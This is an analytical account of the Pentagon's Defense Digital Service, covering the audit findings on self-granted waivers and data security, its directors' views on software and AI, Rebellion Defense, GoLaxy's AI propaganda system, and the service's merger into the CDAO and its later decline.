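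The inspector general concluded that Goldstein had violated policy by using Signal for official business and condoning its use by subordinates, and recommended that the Secretary take "appropriate action". Goldstein was already due to leave at the end of the month. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) lists the recommendation as closed but does not specify what action the Secretary took.

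The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found in December that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken the same messaging policy by sending details of imminent air strikes in Yemen from his personal phone to a Signal group that included a journalist. His breach was more dangerous than anything the investigators attributed to Goldstein, because it revealed when American pilots would be over hostile territory. Yet the inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth's own conduct because it considered his actions one instance of a department-wide problem, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in 'Signalgate' aftermath* (2025).

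### The 2024 audit: waivers and security

The inspector general announced a separate audit in August 2021 to find out whether DDS's engagements had achieved their purpose. In January 2023 a hotline complaint alleged that DDS officials were relying on policy waivers they had granted themselves, and the auditors expanded the audit to cover it. They published their report in May 2024 and upheld the complaint.

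DDS gave the auditors three waivers on its own letterhead, dated between 2017 and 2020 and signed by two former directors. The charter let directors request waivers but not grant them, and nobody from the offices that had issued the rules had approved these. DDS's lawyer said the first waiver had essentially set a precedent, which the next director followed in signing two more. This defense is weak because the first director had no authority to set such a precedent. Requesting approval would not have taken long either, at least under the short deadline in the December 2019 charter. The audit does not name the directors in its waiver findings.

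The waivers set aside seven policies, including those on messaging, cybersecurity and cloud services. They allowed DDS to use unapproved commercial tools for controlled unclassified information, which government rules require agencies to protect. The auditors checked six of the cloud services that DDS used most. DDS put controlled information on all six, although the department had authorized only one for that purpose. The department had cleared two others for ordinary unclassified information and had not authorized the remaining three. According to the waivers themselves, controlled information needed cloud services that met federal security standards.

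One former director also signed an authority to operate, a written acceptance of the risk of running a computer system, for a system belonging to another part of the department. Only an official appointed in writing may accept that risk, and the director had no such appointment. The document allowed staff to discuss controlled information on a text messaging app, whose name is redacted in the public version. It also required them to set the app to delete messages automatically, although federal and department rules required them to keep official messages for at least seven years. DDS officials did not know the document existed because the former director had kept no record of it. A later director withdrew it in November 2022.

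The auditors reported a greater risk of compromise, but no known leak or theft of data. They could not rule one out, because nobody had officially assessed the risks of the tools DDS had been using since 2015. They therefore recommended a search for data that might have been leaked or stolen. At the time of their report, DDS was still using software and cloud services that violated the department's security policies.

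### Why five out of ten is not a success rate

The auditors reviewed ten engagements in detail and found that five had met their intended purpose. They could not tell whether the other five had, because DDS had not kept adequate records of what the client asked for, what the team did or how the work ended. In one case, DDS produced a final report but could not show that the client had received it.

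The auditors reviewed ten of DDS's 92 engagements and warned against projecting their findings, so the review does not show that half of all the engagements succeeded. They sorted the engagements by type and priority and picked examples from most groups, although Defense One's *Defense Digital Service directors used unauthorized tech tools, watchdog finds* says they chose the ten at random. As a result, they reviewed one of 19 short studies of system security but the only project aimed at a technically advanced rival. They also had to include one particular engagement. Without random selection, there is no sound way to calculate how far the ten might differ from the rest.

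The auditors first picked 12 engagements, then dropped one that was too recent to judge and one that DDS had started itself and later abandoned. The abandoned project might well count as a failure, so excluding it could make the results look better than they were. Engagements without records may have been complete successes, so the true number of successes among the remaining ten could be anywhere from five to ten.

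Some engagements with incomplete files passed partly because DDS staff who still worked for the department could describe what they had done, and the client could confirm it. For other engagements, the project managers had left. Much of the evidence had also never existed, because DDS held no reviews after any of the sampled engagements to see whether its solutions worked.

### Weak oversight and the CDAO's response

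The auditors blamed both the directors and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which had given DDS unusual powers without effective controls to ensure that directors used them as intended and kept proper records. Inspector General Robert Storch said that oversight problems had "enabled officials to exceed their authority", according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. Because DDS reported directly to the Secretary, nobody between the director and the department's busiest officials was checking the paperwork.

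The auditors also criticised Washington Headquarters Services (WHS), which provided DDS's administrative support, for failing to ensure that DDS had a records program. WHS officials said they had emailed DDS twice about setting one up and got no answer, but they could not find the emails. The WHS director rejected the auditors' recommendation to ensure that every office WHS supports has such a program, arguing that she could assess other organisations but not force them to comply.

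By then DDS belonged to the CDAO, whose head, Radha Plumb, accepted the findings. She ordered a review of the tools in use, a plan by September 2024 to make them comply with policy, and briefings for senior staff on how to request waivers. She also promised a full records plan by January 2025 and said DDS now reviewed every project after it ended.

The auditors accepted Plumb's plans for seven of their 15 recommendations. They considered another seven unresolved because her review covered only current tools, and they wanted to know what had happened to the data in every tool since 2015. She also proposed to examine the risks to existing data when each tool came up for security approval, but the auditors wanted an immediate check. They were right to insist, since removing an unsafe tool does not recover information already stored on a company's servers. Washington Headquarters Services had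 rejected the remaining recommendation. An undated page on the federal oversight website, where the DoD Office of Inspector General tracks its recommendations, lists all 15 as open.

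## Views on software and AI, and the merger into the CDAO

The best case for giving so small a team such unusual powers came from Lynch himself. He set it out most fully for Mehta in 2019, and it has three steps:

1. Military advantage now depends on software. Distance once protected the United States, and people who wanted to work on encryption had to join the National Security Agency. Lynch thought neither still held, and warned against assuming that adversaries would develop as slowly as the Pentagon had.
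2. People without technical knowledge make highly technical decisions, and the mission suffers. The department's incentives also "drive incorrect behavior", he said, even among people who say the right things.
3. Engineers must therefore "sit at the table" when the department makes these decisions.

Lynch supported this with examples from DDS's own work, including the medical records and the ground software for GPS.

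### The medical records and OCX

The medical records problem fits the argument well because, by Lynch's account, decisions that needed an engineer had been left to doctors and purchasing rules. Lynch said such mistakes can last for years, though fixing them sometimes takes only days or weeks. The Pentagon instead blamed Veterans Affairs software. If that is right, including an engineer in the Pentagon's decisions would not have prevented the problem, although engineers did solve it.

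The GPS example looks worse in hindsight. The Air Force had commissioned the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) to run its GPS satellites from the ground. Lynch said the program "was not going well" when DDS began working with the Air Force and a contractor to automate the work and deploy the software through commercial cloud services. DDS called this approach DevOps, which DevSecOps builds on.

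The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System* (2026). The Space Force, which now runs GPS, had accepted the system from Raytheon in July 2025 after years of factory tests. It then tested OCX with the rest of the GPS network and found problems that could have endangered the existing service. The effort had lasted 16 years, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon pulls the plug* (2026), so it was about five years old when Carter founded DDS.

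DDS did not run OCX and bears little of the blame for its failure. Lynch had cited the program for a narrower point, that the Air Force liked DevOps enough to try it elsewhere. This led to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that grew out of work on a failing system for air operations centers. But OCX weakens the third step of his argument, because the program failed even though engineers were involved.

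The Space Force is keeping the older control system, which it has improved in small steps over the past ten years. Tom Ainsworth, the acting acquisition chief, concluded that the military should buy software in increments and avoid "all or nothing" deliveries. DDS had been recommending much the same thing. Good technical advice seems to have little effect when the advisers cannot change a contract for one enormous system.

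### The technologists who refused

Lynch's argument also depends on engineers being willing to come. Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017, used commercial AI to label and sort drone footage. Google joined through another contractor, and thousands of Google workers protested when they found out. They objected that the company had kept the work secret and that combining AI with surveillance set a dangerous precedent, according to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022). Google did not renew the contract.

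Lynch called the objectors a "vocal minority". He told Mehta that it was better to be "at the table", because otherwise non-technical people would turn to other non-technical people and make "terrible products". He also said that people who did not want to work on weapons could still improve the lives of service members.

This argument answers a worry about bad software better than it answers the protesters, who feared what the technology would do if it worked. An engineer who thinks AI should not help select targets has no reason to make it better at selecting them, and a junior employee involved in the work may have little say over how the military uses the result.

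Lynch's suggestion that the work would go ahead without them is better supported. Palantir's Maven Smart System is now used across the department, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Objections have also continued. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over the company's Pentagon deal, as Michigan Public reported in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

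### What the directors said about AI

Lynch seems to have said little about AI while he ran DDS. In his exit interviews with Mehta and Breaking Defense, he talked about software, cloud computing and talent, but did not bring up AI.

He changed his emphasis within months of leaving. In Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley* (2019), he called AI, computer vision and autonomy "problems that are occurring at this moment". When asked about the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), he said the people who build such technologies may never serve in the military or work for the government. He said that a company could start a new product line with some of the best engineers in the world, but that the department's rules would never let it do the same.

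That view differs considerably from the idea behind DDS, which was to bring those engineers into the government. Lynch may have drawn it from four years of recruiting, but by then he also had a company to promote.

Goldstein also seems to have made few public remarks on AI as director. In October 2020 he mentioned that DDS was working with the JAIC, but he was mostly describing other projects. Olson appears never to have set out a detailed position on AI publicly, although she moved from DDS to a senior post in the Pentagon's new AI office.

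### Rebellion Defense

Lynch founded Rebellion Defense in 2019 with Nicole Camarillo, formerly chief strategist at Army Cyber Command, and Oliver Lewis, a former deputy director of Britain's Government Digital Service. Its backers included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. Rebellion paid for its own product development so it could choose what to build, and it treated the military as its main customer from the start.

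Investors valued Rebellion at $1.15 billion in 2021, when it had about 160 employees. Lynch said in Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* (2021) that AI was "at the core of everything we do". Rebellion had no single set of ethical principles for its products, but Lynch said staff met monthly to discuss what work they would refuse. One former employee later told Vox that managers would not promise to avoid selling to law enforcement or Saudi Arabia. The company pointed Vox to a page of ethical principles on its website.

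Vox found that Rebellion had about $5.5 million in public US military contracts in 2022. Contracting experts thought a company would eventually need about $100 million of government work to justify Rebellion's valuation. An early pitch had described Rebellion as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'", and it won a $700,000 Maven subcontract to analyse captured material such as enemy phone data. Two former employees said it later abandoned the work. A former Pentagon official said a $600,000 experiment for the JAIC also failed, which Rebellion disputed.

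Much of Vox's account comes from seven former employees who spoke anonymously, and some of them had clearly left unhappy. One said the company did not really have any AI products. But three said its cybersecurity product, Nova, worked, and the Air Force and Special Operations Command had bought licenses for it. The contract figures are stronger evidence, though they leave out any classified work.

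Rebellion laid off 90 people and closed its British operations after failing to win a major contract, according to Best of AI's *How Rebellion Defense, the $1 billion military AI startup*, which summarizes a later press investigation. Lynch had left by December 2023, when Rebellion Defense (2023) named Ben FitzGerald, a former Pentagon acquisition official, to succeed an interim chief executive. The company also reported a 50% rise in annual revenue, probably from a low base.

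Rebellion Defense was still in business in February 2026, when its entry in the RankmyAI directory, *Rebellion Defense*, listed it as a seller of AI software that combines data from radar and other sensors to detect threats. The entry gives a staff of 51 to 200, down from about 300 at the company's peak.

### Officials who become contractors

Within months, Lynch went from running a Pentagon office to selling software to the Pentagon for Rebellion. Two of the company's engineers served on President Biden's transition team, and David Recordon, an adviser to the company, took a White House technology job before returning as Rebellion's chief technology officer.

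Critics worry that officials may favor past or future employers, and that companies with friends in office will face less scrutiny. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the same pattern under President Trump. Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal came from the weapons company Anduril, and Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. The Bulletin also found that nine AI companies with defense business raised their yearly spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

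Vox did not report that Lynch had broken any rule. Rebellion is also an odd example of undue influence, because its connections seem to have impressed investors much more than military buyers. Undue influence is still a risk, because the public has little way of knowing which contracts a company would have won without its contacts.

### Goldstein and AI propaganda

Goldstein has said far more about AI since leaving the Pentagon. He leads the Wicked Problems Lab at Vanderbilt University, where he is a research professor of engineering and advises the chancellor on national security, according to Vanderbilt University's *Special episode AI propaganda and democracy* (2025). His best-known work there concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese company that uses AI for propaganda.

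Goldstein obtained 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents and took them to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. Benson told The Record he was "very skeptical" at first. According to Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of its targets and generates false online personas to reach them. ThreatBeat's *Researchers detail new gray zone conflict in AI driven Chinese propaganda* reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Goldstein called it "a whole new sort of level of gray zone conflict", meaning hostile activity that stops short of war.

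The researchers concluded that GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. The evidence for operations in the United States is weaker, since a file on a politician does not prove that anyone tried to influence the politician's voters. The company's own documents may also exaggerate what its technology can do. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

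The Vanderbilt team has since widened its warning in *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. It predicts that China's largest influence operation will be one that "the world will download", apparently meaning freely available Chinese AI models. The GoLaxy documents show what one company built for propaganda, so they are weak evidence about models that other companies release for general use.

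### Why the Pentagon merged four offices

By 2021 the Pentagon had separate offices for software (DDS), AI (the JAIC) and data policy (the Chief Data Officer), along with Advana, an analytics program in the comptroller's office. A senior defense official told Federal News Network that the first three had each operated "as if the others don't exist". They missed chances to combine their work, and nobody was well placed to spot duplication or gaps. The official wanted shared tools that would "integrate data, software and AI", according to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist*.

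This makes sense for AI, which needs usable data to learn from and working software around it. It suited DDS less well, because the office it was joining did not lead the department's work in the fields DDS knew best. More than half of the engagements the auditors classified concerned the security of systems and other assets, and DDS's largest project was a cloud contract. The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) left cybersecurity, cloud and networks with the chief information officer.

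The merger took six months:

- On 8 December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer. Her memo covered the JAIC, DDS and the Chief Data Officer.
- On 1 February 2022, the CDAO began work under an acting head, John Sherman. Hicks added Advana as the fourth body.
- In April the Pentagon named Craig Martell, an executive from the ride-hailing company Lyft, as the first permanent head.
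- On 1 June the CDAO reached full operation. DDS, the JAIC and Advana ceased to exist as separate bodies, and the CDAO spread their staff across its own divisions.

The Chief Data Officer's staff moved too, but by law the officer still reported through the chief information officer. Hicks ordered a draft bill to change this. Breaking Defense had reported in November 2021 that the offices would keep their own leaders under the new official, so the full merger went further than the first plan.

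### What DDS lost and gained

DDS stopped reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense in February 2022, when the CDAO's head became its "intervening supervisor". Its leaders had tended to see that direct reporting line as a key reason they could work quickly, Federal News Network reported. The CDAO also took over the power to request policy waivers that month, with the same deadlines for a reply. The Pentagon dropped the DDS name in June.

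In return, DDS's staff joined an office with broader powers. DDS had needed a military department or another agency to make its purchases, while the CDAO inherited the JAIC's authority to buy for itself. The CDAO also had a legal right to all of the department's data, while DDS could demand access only for its own projects. According to the Department of Defense, the CDAO could also use special hiring rules for technical staff and write policy for the whole department. Former DDS engineers who ran into a bad rule now worked for an office that might be able to change it across the department.

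The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the CDAO's permanent charter, cancelled the DDS charter in November 2024. It requires the CDAO to keep a "cadre of commercially experienced digital services experts", but only for services that support data, analytics and AI. It contains no waiver procedure and does not explain the omission. Six months earlier, auditors had reported that two directors had signed waivers for themselves.

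The merger also relates to an older criticism that small elite teams do not scale. Natalie Vanatta of the Army Cyber Institute warned in 2019 that the military could not expect everyone to be "such a cool cat" as Lynch. Peter Singer, a writer on future warfare, told Breaking Defense that he was "a big fan" of DDS but the country needed something much larger. He suggested a volunteer corps modelled on the Civil Air Patrol, whose private pilots searched for submarines in the Second World War. Lynch partly agreed. He told Mehta that DDS was good at attracting technical talent but he did not see this "across the board".

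Spreading DDS's people through a larger office was one way to share their skills, but it also broke up the team that had been a large part of DDS's appeal to them.

### The resignations of 2025

The Defense Digital Service name was back in use by spring 2025, when Jennifer Hay was director of a team of 14 under that name inside the CDAO. The service had 82 people in 2020, though part of the drop may reflect staff who had moved to other parts of the CDAO.

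Nearly the whole team then resigned. Hay and 11 others took the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Hay said they had stayed as long as they did because they expected the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, to use their skills in its drive to automate the Pentagon. DOGE sidelined them instead, and she concluded that "either we die quickly or we die slowly".

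Every employee Politico interviewed said they would have stayed if not for DOGE. One said that work on countering drones and recruiting technical talent would stop, while the Pentagon said the CDAO would absorb the team's functions. The last members left because of DOGE, but DDS had already lost its independence and most of its staff.

DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* quotes an official who said the CDAO was "clearly in crisis" as leaders and technical staff left. That summer the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, although its 2024 charter had it report directly to the Secretary. An official told MeriTalk that the move would speed up AI work and add no new layers of review, a promise similar to one the Pentagon had made to DDS in 2021.

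### War Force

In June 2026 the Pentagon returned to the idea of short tours for technologists with War Force, which offers young recruits two-year posts with access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, 2026). It aims to hire hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data (Jamison, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*, 2026). War Force is part of Tech Force, a wider program of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency (Graham, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026).

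War Force could be several times the size of DDS, which partly addresses Singer's objection. But Lynch wanted people who had already "built and shipped products". Young recruits will need experienced engineers to learn from, and the CDAO lost many of its own in 2025.
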